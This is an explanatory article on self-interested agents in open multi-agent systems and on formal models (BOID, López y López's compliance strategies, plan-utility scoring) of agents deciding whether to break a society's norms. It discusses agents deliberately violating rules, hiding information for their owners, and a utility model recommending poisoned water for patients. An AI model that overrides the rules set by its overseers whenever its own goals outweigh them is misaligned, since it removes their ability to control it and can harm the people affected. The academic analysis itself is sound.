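# Self-interested software agents in open systems: personal goals against the norms of the societies they join

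## From agents designed to help each other to agents with different owners

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. The agents may all belong to one organisation, or each may have a different owner, the person or organisation it acts for. When the agents have different owners, nobody can assume that they will help one another or follow the rules of the environment they share. For example, an agent bidding in an electronic market sometimes cannot both serve its owner's goals and follow the market's rules. Research on how such agents make decisions, and on what happens to groups of them, dates back to the mid-1980s and borrows heavily from game theory, law and sociology.

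### The benevolent agent assumption

The field began as distributed artificial intelligence, and much of its early work was on distributed problem solving, in which one designer builds a set of agents and divides among them a task too large or too scattered for a single program. In a factory, for example, each scheduling agent might look after one machine. If the milling machine falls behind, the lathe's agent gives up its slot, because the designer wrote it to serve the output of the whole plant. If the designer finds a better rule, they can install it in every agent by the next morning. The hard problems are engineering problems: how to split the work, who needs which data, and how to keep two agents from claiming the same tool.

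In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) named the assumption behind this work the benevolent agent assumption. Virtually everyone in the field had assumed that agents have identical goals, or at least goals that do not conflict, and so trade data and carry out whatever tasks the others request. The assumption suits a factory well enough, but they objected that it leaves out most of the possible interactions between intelligent agents, since agents without conflict have nothing to negotiate. They also argued that methods built on it generally could not cope once goals diverged.

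One of Rosenschein and Genesereth's examples is an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another secretary, automated or human, while properly representing its owner's wishes. If the owner hates early mornings and the other side proposes eight o'clock, a benevolent secretary would agree because the other side asked, and would serve its owner badly. A secretary that refused everything would be no better, since both owners want to meet. Rosenschein and Genesereth insist that conflict between agents exists but is not total. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies may have different goals and still need to cooperate, and even enemies may both gain by avoiding combat for a while. Robots building a space station together share one overall purpose but will still get in each other's way when fuel runs low or parts drift off.

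The 1985 paper's remedy was a deal-making mechanism in which agents exchange promises and must carry out any deal they make. The mechanism didn't require agents to share goals, but it still guaranteed that they would keep their agreements, a guarantee that research on norms also gives up.

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out the same divide in research on negotiation. Some researchers use "negotiation" for a way of distributing tasks and resources inside a system that has a global utility, a single measure of how well the whole is doing. Others use it for dealings between agents that serve distinct parties, where each agent has its own utility function and no global measure plays any part in the design, even implicitly. A designer working with a global utility can make an agent take a loss for the good of the whole, but without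 one, the agent's owner would have to agree to the loss and has no obvious reason to. At most, whoever runs the system can set the rules of interaction so that owners benefit from building agents that behave well.

*Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, by Mohamed and Huhns, identifies two rival uses of the word "benevolent". Jennings and Wooldridge, among others, call an agent benevolent if it helps whenever another agent asks. Rosenschein and Genesereth call an agent benevolent if its goals coincide with the others' goals or do not conflict with them. Durfee and colleagues objected that agents that share a goal are really selfish, since they act only to further their own interpretation of it. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but two agents with the same goal may indeed interpret it differently and then work against each other. Here, a benevolent agent is one that others can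 count on for help, whether because it shares their goals or because it has none that conflict with them.

Mohamed and Huhns themselves defend a more independent kind of benevolence. Their example is a driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road, even though steering round it would be quicker. Nobody has asked the driver to help, and there is no immediate reward. The driver would not stop with a heart-attack patient in the car. A software agent might similarly clear the database locks left by a dead process.

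In the experiments reported in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents running on large language models helped each other less when they had fewer turns to finish their own tasks. They did favours for other agents at a rate of 86% with fifteen turns, 43% with eight and zero with four, although with four turns they still completed 98% of their own tasks. An explicit instruction to help raised the four-turn rate to 87%, so the agents were able to help within that limit. A designer can measure benevolence in such a system instead of assuming it, but relying on it would mean relying on the agents having spare turns.

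### Self-interested, not malicious

A self-interested agent acts for its own or its owner's goals and helps others only when it has a reason to, but it doesn't wish them harm. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a husband and wife who have one car and work in different places. Each would do best individually by taking the car, but that would leave the other stranded. They can combine their plans by having him drop her off and drive on, though this makes his trip longer. At the weekend he needs the garage empty for his carpentry, and she helps him unintentionally by taking the car to a baseball game. The side effects of actions in a shared world are enough to produce both conflict and accidental help. A malicious agent, by contrast, treats the other's loss as a gain, so a compromise that would satisfy a self-interested agent may not work with a malicious one.

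An agent may also bargain for its owner's interests rather than its own. The automated secretary has no stake in when the meeting takes place, but it bargains hard with everyone else because it is entirely at its owner's service. An agent can therefore be selfless towards its owner and self-interested towards everyone else, as is usually the case in commerce. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, a chapter on rules for multi-agent systems, treat agents in such settings as mere representatives of people. The rules then apply to the people, who bear the consequences when an agent breaks them, much as a business owner answers to the government for a filing that an accountant prepared. The term "personal goal" here covers any goal that comes from an agent's own motivations or from its owner, as opposed to one that comes from a norm.

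### What makes a system open

If each machine in the factory instead belonged to a separate firm, each firm would send an agent to negotiate over orders and delivery dates. When the milling firm was running late, the lathe firm's agent would give up a slot only in return for something, and it might understate its spare capacity to get a better price. No one person could rewrite all the agents. If the terms were bad enough, the lathe firm would withdraw its agent and look for work elsewhere.

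The same contrast has come back with language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents within one organisation from agents deployed by different organisations or individuals. The first kind can work under shared oversight, common coordination protocols and aligned objectives. The second may have none of these, and may have adversarial aims. The paper analyses only the first kind, where it can assume that somebody controls how the agents are set up, which is not the case in an open system.

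Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, count a system as open if the internal architecture of its agents is not public, the agents do not necessarily share a notion of global utility, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions in advance. Many other researchers add that agents can enter and leave at any time. Artikis and Pitt leave this out of their definition, but it matters in practice. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that newcomers bring new goals and possibly new strategies, so an arrangement that worked among the old members may no longer work.

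Each property removes an advantage that the factory's designer had. Different parties build the agents, so no one can build good behaviour into all of them. The agents' internal workings are hidden, so others can only infer from an agent's behaviour whether it intends to keep a rule. Conflicting aims give some agents a reason to break rules, and Artikis and Pitt therefore expect non-conformance to be common. They also allow for agents that try to conform and fail. Exit can weaken the threat of punishment because an agent may leave before it is punished, but agents cannot always leave freely. In an example from *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2004), an agent that joins a credit bureau to borrow money cannot leave until it has repaid the loan.

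If nobody can program the members, the remaining option is to set norms for them, which are rules about what they ought to do, with consequences attached. A society here is a set of agents, the norms that govern them, and the authorities that issue and enforce those norms.

### The parts of a norm

A norm is a rule about what certain agents ought or ought not to do in a given context. *Social Power and Norms*, a Southampton doctoral thesis (López y López, 2003), breaks norms down into seven parts and applies the scheme to everyday rules such as council tax, a local tax on British households.

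| Part | What it holds | The council tax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | The agents that have to satisfy the norm | Everyone over 18 |
| Beneficiaries | The agents that gain if the addressees do so | The city council |
| Context | The situation in which the norm applies | November each year |
| Exceptions | Situations that excuse an addressee | Being a full-time student |
| Normative goals | The state of affairs to bring about or avoid | Payment of the tax |
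| Rewards | What an addressee gains by satisfying the norm | None |
| Punishments | What an addressee suffers for not satisfying it | A fine of up to £100 |

A factory rule fills the empty row. Workers who make the required number of pieces get their salary, and the rest are fired.

Only the addressees, the context and the normative goals are compulsory, because a norm must apply to someone, in some situation, and require something. The formal version also keeps the context separate from the exceptions, so that an agent can always tell whether the norm applies, and keeps rewards separate from punishments. The context determines when a norm becomes relevant to an agent. For example, a library's rule of silence becomes relevant when the agent enters the library.

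The central part is a goal rather than an action, so the agent can choose how to achieve it. The council wants its money and does not mind how it is paid. Prohibitions have the same form, but the goal is a state to avoid. A family rule that children must be home by nine or go without dinner becomes a rule against being out after nine. Norms also differ in which optional parts they have. Obligations and prohibitions always carry a punishment. Commitments between particular agents carry a reward, as when Mike buys the cinema tickets and Ron pays for dinner. Social codes, such as giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger, carry neither, and agents follow them out of sympathy or a wish to fit in.

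Offenders do not usually punish themselves, so *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, adds a second norm that sets out the enforcer's duty when the first is violated. If students must pay for their rooms, for example, the second norm specifies what the hall manager must do about a student who refuses. This limits punishment to the agents entitled to impose it. Otherwise, several agents might punish the same offence, or a selfish agent might demand an undeserved penalty. The hall manager may also fail to act. Another norm can cover that failure, but it may need a further norm to enforce it, and so on without end. López y López and colleagues leave it to whoever writes the norms to decide where to stop. This problem has practical importance in an open system because the enforcer may well be self-interested too.

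### Rules that agents can break

A system can make a rule effective through regimentation or enforcement. Regimentation builds the rule into the system so that violations are impossible. Enforcement leaves violations possible but detects and punishes them. Noriega and colleagues, who use "regulation" for what others call "enforcement", illustrate the difference with a bank. The bank's software can prevent an account from being overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

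Systems don't regiment everything, mostly because they can regiment only what happens inside them. A marketplace can automatically reject a badly formed bid, but it can't make a seller ship the goods. Noriega and colleagues add a conceptual reason, which is that a constraint an agent cannot violate is more like a law of physics than a norm, and it leaves the agent nothing to decide.

One early approach to norms, artificial social systems, avoided the difficulty by assuming that every agent obeys a set of "social laws" that the designer works out in advance, for instance for mobile robots that share a grid. Artikis and Pitt consider this a weakness for open systems, and note that Shoham and Tennenholtz, two of the approach's originators, had conceded that agents do not always obey the laws. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) includes the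 possibility of disobedience in its definition of the field. Agents can decide whether to follow the norms, so norms are soft constraints rather than hard ones, and somebody has to monitor behaviour and apply the sanctions.

Accepting a norm is therefore different from complying with it. In the framework of López y López and colleagues, an agent that accepts a norm must recognise that it is one of the addressees and that the norm comes from an authority it acknowledges. An agent that joins a society accepts the society's norms in this sense. It decides separately whether to satisfy any of them on a given occasion, depending on its other goals, and formal models differ in how they represent that decision. A driver doing ninety on a road with a limit of seventy may know the limit, agree that it applies and be ready to pay the fine. López y López and colleagues mention software agents that must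 agree to respect confidentiality and copyright before a private database lets them in. The agreement gives the agent access, but the database's owner has learned little from it about what the agent will do with the data.

### Where conflicts come from

López y López and colleagues give three reasons why a model of autonomous agents has to allow for deliberate violation: an agent's goals can conflict with a society's norms, those norms can conflict with each other, and an agent may belong to more than one society. The automated secretary can illustrate all three. Suppose its owner's firm belongs to a research consortium with its own norms for arranging meetings.

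The consortium requires every secretary to accept the earliest time when all participants are free. The owner wants mornings kept clear for writing, but the earliest common time is a Tuesday morning, so the norm conflicts with a personal goal. One school of thought holds that agents should be socially responsible and put the society's goals first. López y López and colleagues disagree, arguing that an agent may do better to take the punishment than to lose a goal that matters more to it. The socially responsible approach is also impractical in an open system, because nobody can ensure that other people's agents are built that way.

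Suppose the consortium also requires a definite answer to every invitation within an hour, and forbids a definite answer before the chair has confirmed a room. On most days the secretary can follow both norms, but when the chair takes two hours, the secretary has to break one of them. In her thesis, López y López attributes some conflicts of this kind to a poorly designed set of norms, and suggests that agents caught in them can provide useful information for improving it. Self-interest doesn't cause this conflict, since a perfectly benevolent secretary would face it too.

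Finally, the firm forbids the secretary to reveal whom its owner is meeting, while the consortium requires a reason for every refusal, and the honest reason is a meeting with a client. Each society's norms may be consistent on their own, but the secretary belongs to both societies, and there may be no higher authority to settle which norm gives way. Whether it obeys the firm or the consortium, it breaks a norm that it accepted when it joined. Boella and colleagues describe a similar problem in a virtual community of resource providers, each of which may have its own normative system. They ask how one provider's system can authorise access in another's, and how global policies could govern the local ones.

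## Formal models of an agent weighing a norm against its own goals

A norm can clash with what an agent's owner wants. Suppose a manufacturing firm's purchasing agent joins an online marketplace to buy steel. The marketplace requires every buyer to publish the prices it pays. The firm would rather keep them secret, a goal with an importance of 6, because rivals could work out its costs from them. The marketplace suspends buyers that don't publish, and a suspension would hinder the firm's goal of having steel for next month's production, which has an importance of 9. Buyers that do publish get a small rebate, which would help the firm's goal of cutting the department's expenses, which has an importance of 1. The agent accepts that the rule applies to it, but it still has to decide whether to publish.

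In some formal models, an agent settles conflicts between norms and its own goals by a fixed priority, with obligations always overriding desires or the reverse. In others, it compares the importance of the goals that a particular norm affects. In a third group, it scores whole plans by the goals they achieve and the norms they break.

### A fixed order of priority

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) starts from an agent that faces more demands than it can meet. Its main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to follow, rather than how to achieve them. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the architecture has a component for each. Beliefs are how the agent expects the world to be. Obligations are external motives, such as norms, and desires are internal ones. Intentions result from earlier decisions and keep the agent from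 reopening every decision whenever something new turns up.

Each component contains rules of the form "if this holds, conclude that", and the conclusions can contradict each other. Broersen and colleagues list fifteen types of conflict, one for every combination of the four components. Some conflicts arise inside a single component, as when an agent ought to be both honest and polite, but the honest answer would be rude. In a typical conflict between an obligation and a desire, someone wants to smoke in their office, which is in a non-smoking area.

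The agent resolves these conflicts through the order in which it applies its rules. It starts with a set that contains only its observations. A rule is applicable if its condition is already in the set and the opposite of its conclusion is not. The agent picks the applicable rule with the highest priority, adds its conclusion to the set, and checks the rules again, since the new conclusion may make others applicable. It stops when no rule adds anything new. An early conclusion blocks any later one that contradicts it, so the component whose rules the agent applies first prevails in a conflict. Broersen and colleagues call the finished set an extension, and a planning component uses it to work out what to do.

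There are 24 ways to rank four components, but Broersen and colleagues consider mainly the six that put beliefs first. They call agents with these rankings realistic, because an agent that put desires before beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. For example, an agent may want a long holiday but believe that it can't get time off work, and that without time off there will be no holiday. A realistic agent concludes that there will be no holiday. If the agent applied the desire first, it would conclude that it will have a holiday despite getting no time off.

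A realistic agent is "social" if its obligations override its desires and "selfish" if its desires override its obligations. In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) keep these labels and call an agent "stable" if its intentions override both its desires and its obligations. A stable agent may break a norm even if it is social. For example, if it already intends to go to the cinema when it learns that it ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders.

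The 2001 paper's fullest example is a trip to a conference. The agent believes the secretary has booked an expensive flight. It intends to go to the conference, and it has an obligation not to spend too much if it goes. It would like to stay in a good hotel. It also believes it can keep the cost down in two ways, by combining a cheap flight with a good hotel or an expensive flight with a cheap hotel.

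One example is a social agent that ranks its beliefs first, then its intentions, obligations and desires. It starts with the belief that its flight to a conference is expensive, then adds its intention to attend. This intention triggers an obligation not to spend too much, which the agent adds as a goal. The agent returns to its beliefs after every new conclusion, and it now infers that with an expensive flight it can meet this goal only by staying in a cheap hotel. When it reaches its desire for a good hotel, its set of conclusions already contains the opposite, so the desire has no effect. The obligation concerns only the total cost, so the agent needs its beliefs to discover that this rules out the good hotel.

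A selfish agent that ranks desires above obligations has the same beliefs and intention, but adds the good hotel before it considers the obligation. According to Broersen and colleagues, it ends up with the conference, the expensive flight and the good hotel, but not the goal of saving money. This result also requires the agent to believe that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much, a rule the paper does not list. Without that belief, nothing would block the obligation, and the agent would adopt the goal of saving money alongside a trip that costs too much.

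Some conflicts need more than a ranking of components. In an example Broersen and colleagues take from Dignum and colleagues, Al is obliged to do a task for Bob and an incompatible task for Chris. Al must also tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. This duty doesn't exist until Al decides against Bob, but it should influence the decision, since Al might lose his reputation for reliability by keeping quiet. In the fuller version of the architecture, the agent therefore works out several complete extensions before committing to one. Broersen and colleagues suggest ways to choose between them, such as picking one at random or preferring those that contain more desires. They concede that all of these have drawbacks and leave the problem to later research.

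In the marketplace, a social BOID agent publishes its prices. A selfish one keeps them secret if it believes it can't both publish them and keep them secret. Neither agent uses the figures of 6 and 9, so the selfish agent would choose secrecy even if it were worth almost nothing and a suspension would ruin the firm. A designer could represent the suspension by adding a desire for steel and a belief that buyers must publish to go on buying. The selfish agent would then publish if its desire for steel ranked above its desire for secrecy. But its decision would depend on the ranking of individual desires, and knowing that the agent is selfish would no longer be enough to predict what it will do.

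### Comparing the goals at stake

In the model that López y López and colleagues use, the agent compares goals directly. It has motivations, which are desires or preferences that give it reasons to pursue its goals. In her thesis, López y López gives each motivation an intensity, which changes with the agent's beliefs. The importance of a goal is the intensity of the strongest motivation behind it, and the importance of a set of goals is that of its most important goal. She notes that a sum would serve her purposes equally well.

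A norm is conflicting if achieving its normative goals would hinder any of the agent's current goals. For example, a rule that requires a firm to publish information is conflicting if it hinders the firm's goal of secrecy. A rule that buyers must list a contact address would probably not hinder any of the agent's goals. An agent can use one strategy for conflicting norms and another for the rest.

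Punishments and rewards can motivate an agent only if they affect its goals. López y López gives the example of a mother who promises her son a spinach pie if he cleans his room. The promise won't motivate him if he doesn't like spinach. Similarly, the threat of suspension would do little to deter a firm that had already bought all the steel it needed.

In the simplest strategies, the agent ignores its own goals. A social agent complies with every norm, and a rebellious agent refuses every norm. A fearful agent complies if the norm carries any punishment, even one that wouldn't hurt it, and a greedy agent complies if the norm carries any reward, even a useless one.

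Two other strategies take goals into account. A pressured agent complies with a conflicting norm when the goals that the punishment would hinder are more important than the goals that compliance would hinder. If the norm is not conflicting, the agent complies as long as the punishment would hinder at least one goal. An opportunistic agent applies the same rules to the goals that the reward would help. A selfish agent combines the two strategies.

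| Strategy | Reason for the decision | Does the purchasing agent publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Social | It complies with every norm | Yes |
| Rebellious | It refuses every norm | No |
| Fearful | There is a punishment | Yes |
| Greedy | There is a reward | Yes |
| Pressured | Suspension hinders a goal worth 9, publishing hinders one worth 6 | Yes |
| Opportunistic | The rebate helps a goal worth 1, publishing hinders one worth 6 | No |
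| Selfish | The suspension alone is reason enough | Yes, going by the thesis's prose |

Publishing saves the steel, so the fearful and greedy agents both make the right choice for the firm, but only by luck. The fearful agent would have published even to avoid a one-penny fine. The greedy agent would have published for the rebate even without the threat of suspension, giving up a goal worth 6 to help one worth 1.

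The selfish agent's decision is harder to determine because the two strategies it combines lead to different decisions. López y López first describes it as complying only when a punishment threatens one of its interests or a reward benefits one. She later lists the two grounds for complying with a conflicting norm separately, which also suggests that either is enough. If so, the purchasing agent publishes, since 9 is greater than 6.

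The thesis's formal definition, however, joins the two strategies with "and", so the agent complies if the pressured and opportunistic strategies both recommend it and refuses if both recommend refusal. The purchasing agent satisfies neither condition, so the formula gives no decision. The next chapter adds that agents reject norms in any case it hasn't described. If that applied here, the agent would lose a goal worth 9 to protect one worth 6, which would be odd for a selfish agent. It makes more sense to follow the thesis's prose description. Changing "and" to "or" in the condition for complying would repair the formula, since the agent would then comply if either strategy recommended it and refuse only if neither did.

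Selfish agents also reject harmless norms when neither the punishment nor the reward affects their goals. If the marketplace asked buyers to list a contact address and did nothing to those who didn't, a selfish agent wouldn't list one. López y López points out that complying with even a harmless norm takes a little computational effort. She also defines two kinds of agent that follow every harmless norm. One is selfish only about conflicting norms, so it would publish its prices. The other refuses every conflicting norm, including the one to publish prices.

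These strategies include some earlier models as special cases. Dignum and colleagues, for instance, had described agents that fulfil an obligation only if being punished would be worse for them than complying. López y López identifies this behaviour with the pressured strategy. *Constraining autonomy through norms* (Luck, d'Inverno and López y López, 2002) had already proposed a set of compliance strategies and tested them in simulations.

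The thesis includes three more strategies in which the agent watches what others do. In simple imitation, it copies another agent's decision to comply with or refuse the same norm. In reasoned imitation, it also looks at what happened to the other agent. The purchasing agent would publish its prices if it saw another buyer suspended for hiding them, but not if that buyer went unpunished. In reciprocation, the agent complies if the agents that would benefit from its compliance have complied with norms that benefited it.

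Under López y López's definitions of the two kinds of imitation, a single example gives an agent a reason to comply or not to comply. A purchasing agent that had seen one buyer suspended and another go unpunished would therefore have reasons for both decisions. She suggests that in later versions the agent could copy the majority or consider the probability of punishment.

### What the decision does to the agent's other goals

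After deciding, the agent has to revise its goals. If it complies, it adds the normative goals and drops any goals that they hinder. It also drops the goals that the reward helps, on the assumption that whoever pays the reward will take care of them. If it refuses, it drops the goals that the punishment will hinder. The rule for all its norms together is:

new goals = (old goals ∪ N) \ (H ∪ R ∪ P)

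N is the set of normative goals from the norms the agent has decided to follow, H is the set of goals they hinder, and R is the set of goals that benefit from their rewards. P is the set of goals that the punishments for refused norms will hinder. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and \ removes the second set's members from the first.

The purchasing agent starts with three goals: keeping its prices secret, getting the steel and cutting expenses. If it decides to publish its prices, it adds publication as a goal, drops secrecy because the two conflict, and drops cutting expenses because the rebate will lower them. It is left with the goals of publishing its prices and getting the steel. If it refuses to publish, it drops the goal of getting the steel and keeps the other two.

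Under this rule, the agent gives up the steel as soon as it decides not to publish, before anyone has suspended it. López y López and colleagues describe this as how agents accept the consequences of their decisions. But the agent may give up too soon, since according to the thesis it may still find another way to achieve a hindered goal. The firm might buy its steel elsewhere, for example, but the update removes the goal anyway. The update treats rewards the same way, so a rebate that covered only part of the intended saving would still remove the whole expenses goal.

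### Scoring whole plans

An agent can avoid this problem by considering what it will do next before it decides about the norm. In the model of Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, the agent generates every plan that achieves at least one of its goals, including plans that break norms. It then gives each plan a score:

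utility of a plan = total value of the goals it achieves − total penalties for the norms it violates

The agent carries out the plan with the highest utility, or any one of them if several tie. If something interrupts the plan, such as another agent's action, the agent plans again from its current state, taking account of any new goals or norms. Shams and colleagues implemented the model in a form of logic programming and proved that the implementation is sound and complete, meaning that it finds exactly the plans the model allows.

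In this model, an agent triggers a norm by carrying out a particular action. The norm then either obliges the agent to carry out a second action before a deadline or forbids that second action until the deadline has passed. Each norm has a penalty, and the agent triggers the norm again each time it repeats the first action. If a norm obliges an agent to publish the price after a purchase, an agent that makes ten purchases and never publishes a price could incur ten penalties.

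In Shams and colleagues' example, a software agent draws up plans for people responding to an earthquake. The responders have two goals. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, water and medicines. Organising a survivors' camp is worth 18 and requires a secured area and a shelter. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the agent to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting poison in it, with a penalty of 10.

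A plan that achieves both goals and breaks neither norm has a utility of 43. A plan that achieves both goals but breaks a norm by building the shelter too early has a utility of 38, so the agent will wait if it can still achieve both goals. A model that represented only the choice of whether to obey the norm could miss the option of building the shelter later, without a violation.

Whether the agent obeys the water norm depends on the values assigned to its goals and to the penalty. If the poisoned supply is the only one, stopping it would make the hospital impossible. Obeying the norm would then leave only the camp, worth 18, while breaking it would give 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, so the agent would recommend running the hospital on poisoned water. The penalty of 10 is the formula's only term for the patients' safety, and it would have to exceed 25 before the agent stopped the water.

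In the marketplace, buying and publishing achieves the steel goal and the expenses goal, for a utility of 9 + 1 = 10. The formula has no term for rewards, so the rebate counts only through the goal it helps to achieve. Buying without publishing keeps the prices secret but leads to a suspension, so the agent loses the steel and is left with a utility of 6. Treating the suspension as a penalty of 9 instead would give the same result, as long as the agent didn't count the loss twice. Publishing is the better choice, as it was with the pressured strategy.

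Suppose that a supplier outside the marketplace can also deliver the steel and doesn't require anyone to publish prices. Buying from this supplier gets the agent both the steel and secrecy, for a utility of 15. It doesn't break the marketplace's norm, because the agent never makes the purchase that would trigger it. An agent using the compliance strategies in the thesis would not find this plan, since those strategies only cover whether to follow or refuse a norm that already applies. The outside supplier might charge more, but under the formula the higher price would lower the plan's utility only if it kept the agent from achieving one of its goals.

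Plan utility also differs from López y López's model by adding up the values of goals. Suppose publishing would hinder three goals worth 4 each instead of one worth 6. A pressured agent compares only the most important goal on each side, 9 against 4, and publishes. An agent that adds up values would keep the prices secret, since the three goals are worth 12 together and the goals that favour publishing are worth only 10. Adding can also lead an agent to publish when a selfish agent would refuse. If secrecy is worth 6, the suspension threatens a goal worth 4 and the rebate helps one worth 3, neither incentive alone outweighs secrecy, but together they are worth 7.

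The choice between a sum and a maximum, which the thesis treats as a detail, can therefore reverse the decision. Adding seems more sensible when the goals are independent, since losing three things is usually worse than losing one of them. But when goals overlap, for example when two of them are different ways of getting the same steel, an agent that adds would count the same benefit twice.

### Should agents be able to break norms?

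All of these models allow violations. López y López and colleagues anticipate the objection that norms exist to prevent conflicts between agents and to coordinate them, so conflicts will return as soon as agents can break the rules. The thesis accepts that agents that always obey are important for systems that need total control. Broersen and colleagues mention a similar argument from computer science, that a program already represents ideal behaviour. On this view, breaking a rule is a bug, and a program must never do it, just as it must never fail.

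López y López and colleagues reply that norms prevent conflicts but also cause some. Broersen and colleagues add that an agent with conflicting obligations must be able to drop one in favour of another. This point is persuasive, because even a perfectly obedient agent can be caught between two norms, as the automated secretary was when the chair took too long to confirm a room. To rule out violations entirely, a designer would need norms that never clash in any situation the agents might meet.

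The thesis also defends violations with the example of a robotic lawnmower that has a norm to avoid lakes, which protects it from damage. If the lawnmower can only avoid hitting a child by veering towards a lake, it should break the norm. The designer could have written in an exception for children, but would have had to foresee the need for it, along with exceptions for dogs, picnickers and anything else that might be on a lawn. An agent that can compare the importance of its goals can handle cases that nobody listed.

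But the lawnmower example shows only that agents need some judgement about when to follow norms. It doesn't show that they should be free to break norms for their owners' profit, because the lawnmower breaks the norm for someone else's benefit and at a risk to itself. The best defence available for a purchasing agent that hides its prices is that firms will build such agents whether or not anyone approves, and the people who run the marketplace need to know how they will behave. Those people can't learn which punishments they need from a model in which every agent obeys. Using López y López's model, they can work out that, with goals worth 6, 9 and 1, the threat of suspension will persuade a selfish agent to publish its prices and the rebate alone will not.

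The alternative is to build socially responsible agents, which put the society's goals before their own. López y López and colleagues cite *Organizations and Normative Agents* (Dastani, Dignum and Dignum, 2002) for this proposal. Such an agent would publish its prices however much secrecy was worth to the firm. It resembles the BOID agents that rank obligations above everything except beliefs. López y López and colleagues reply that an agent may reasonably prefer a punishment to the loss of an important goal. This argument takes the agent's point of view and doesn't show that the society would be better off. Shams and colleagues' defence of occasional violations has the same limit, since their agent maximises its own utility.

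Other researchers have looked for a compromise between individual and social interests. Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, propose a decision principle meant to let both the agent and the whole system perform well, and test it on agents that unload lorries at a warehouse. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially intelligent reasoning for autonomous agents*, observe that individual and social concerns often conflict, and design an agent that changes its decision-making strategy to suit its context and resources and can learn from past encounters. Woodgate, in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, builds principles from moral philosophy into agents so that they consider the needs of everyone with a stake in the decision.

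Caring about others differs from obeying norms. An agent that considers everyone's needs might break a norm that helps nobody, or follow a useful one that carries no punishment. The compromises also share a practical problem with the original proposal, since every firm in the marketplace would have to choose to adopt them. A firm might soon replace an agent that gave up profitable secrets.

The dispute is partly about what values agents should have rather than how they should make decisions. López y López describes the social strategy as suitable for an agent whose social concerns matter more to it than any personal goal. An agent that compares the importance of its goals would behave in much the same way if it had a very strong motivation to serve the society. Similarly, the lawnmower avoids the child only if doing so is more important to it than staying out of the lake.

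### Where the numbers come from

López y López and colleagues assume a function that gives the importance of any set of goals, and say that explaining how to obtain the value is beyond the scope of their paper. The thesis derives importance from the intensity of motivations, but doesn't explain what sets the intensities or how they change, and its simulations use random values. Shams and colleagues take the values of goals and the penalties for violations as given, and in BOID the designer chooses the order of priority. The firm can use these models to work out what an agent should do with a given set of priorities, but not to decide whether 6 is the right figure for secrecy.

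In practice, the figures would have to come from the owner. A purchasing manager could probably say that steel matters more than secrecy, but might struggle to say by how much. The pressured strategy needs only the order, since any figures that put steel above secrecy lead the agent to publish. Plan utility adds values together, so its result also depends on how far apart they are. It can take more into account than the pressured strategy, but it requires information the owner may not have.

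The values can also change while the norm stays the same. If the firm is about to bid for a large contract, the importance of secrecy might rise from 6 to 10. A pressured agent that published its prices in March would then refuse in June, even though its strategy and the punishment were the same. The marketplace has no access to the agent's motivations, so the refusal would come without warning.

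The agent also needs a strategy and some way to tell which goals a norm affects. López y López says her model doesn't cover how to choose a suitable strategy for a particular norm. She also acknowledges that detecting conflicts between goals can be computationally intractable in the general case, and suggests that implementations could use simpler methods, such as pattern matching. Shams and colleagues' agent doesn't need to identify conflicts in advance, because they show up as lost goals or penalties in its plans, but it has to generate the plans first.

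López y López and colleagues assume for simplicity that the society always applies punishments and gives rewards. Shams and colleagues' formula similarly deducts the full penalty for every violation. A pressured agent therefore treats the suspension as a certain loss of 9, even if the marketplace rarely checks who has published. If the marketplace caught only half of the offenders, an agent that allowed for this would value the threat at 4.5. Because this is less than 6, the agent would keep its prices secret.

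## Formal models of belonging to several societies at once

An agent that can belong to several societies has to decide which ones to join as well as which norms to obey. These decisions affect each other because one society's norms may be impossible to keep alongside another's. The purchasing agent, for example, publishes its prices so that the marketplace won't suspend it. If it also joined a buyers' consortium that forbids members to publish prices, it would have to break a norm or leave one of the societies.

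### Joining

In the model of López y López and colleagues, an agent joins a society to achieve goals that it could not achieve outside, or could not achieve as easily. It first works out what it would receive, which is everything the norms require other members to do for its benefit, plus any rewards for carrying out its own duties. Its duties are the normative goals of every norm that would apply to it as a member. It then checks which of its current goals the society would help and which its duties would hinder, and joins if:

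importance of the goals helped ≥ importance of the goals hindered

López y López and colleagues call this the social satisfaction condition. Their description in words is slightly stricter because it requires the goals that are helped to be more important, so the two versions differ in a tie.

Suppose the marketplace requires sellers to deliver what they sell, which helps the firm's goal of getting steel, worth 9. The rebate helps the goal of cutting expenses, worth 1, and the duty to publish hinders the goal of secrecy, worth 6. The agent joins whether it compares the most important goal helped with the most important goal hindered, 9 against 6, or compares the totals, 10 against 6.

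The comparison assumes that everyone will obey the norms. The agent counts the steel as gained, as if every seller will deliver, and its secrecy as lost, even if it intends to hide its prices. The formula leaves out the punishment for hiding them. An agent that expected frequent violations, including its own, would need different figures for both its gains and its losses.

López y López notes in her thesis that earlier research on membership took the society's point of view, in which someone selects agents for their capabilities. She regards her model as complementary to that work. A society can also refuse an agent, as when a marketplace turns away a buyer that wants to join.

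### Staying and leaving

The same condition gives an agent a reason to stay in a society, but the condition can later fail. Once the firm has enough steel for the year, getting more may be worth only 2, too little to make up for the loss of secrecy. López y López and colleagues describe four other reasons to stay, all arising from the agent's ties to other members.

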